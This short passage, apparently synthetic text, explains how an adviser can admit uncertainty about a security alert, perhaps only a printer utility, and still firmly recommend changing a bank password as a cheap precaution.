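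An adviser can be uncertain about the threat and still be firm about what to do. For example, it might say, "This may well be a printer utility, but change your bank password now." This tells the user that the alert may be false but that the five-minute precaution is still worth taking.
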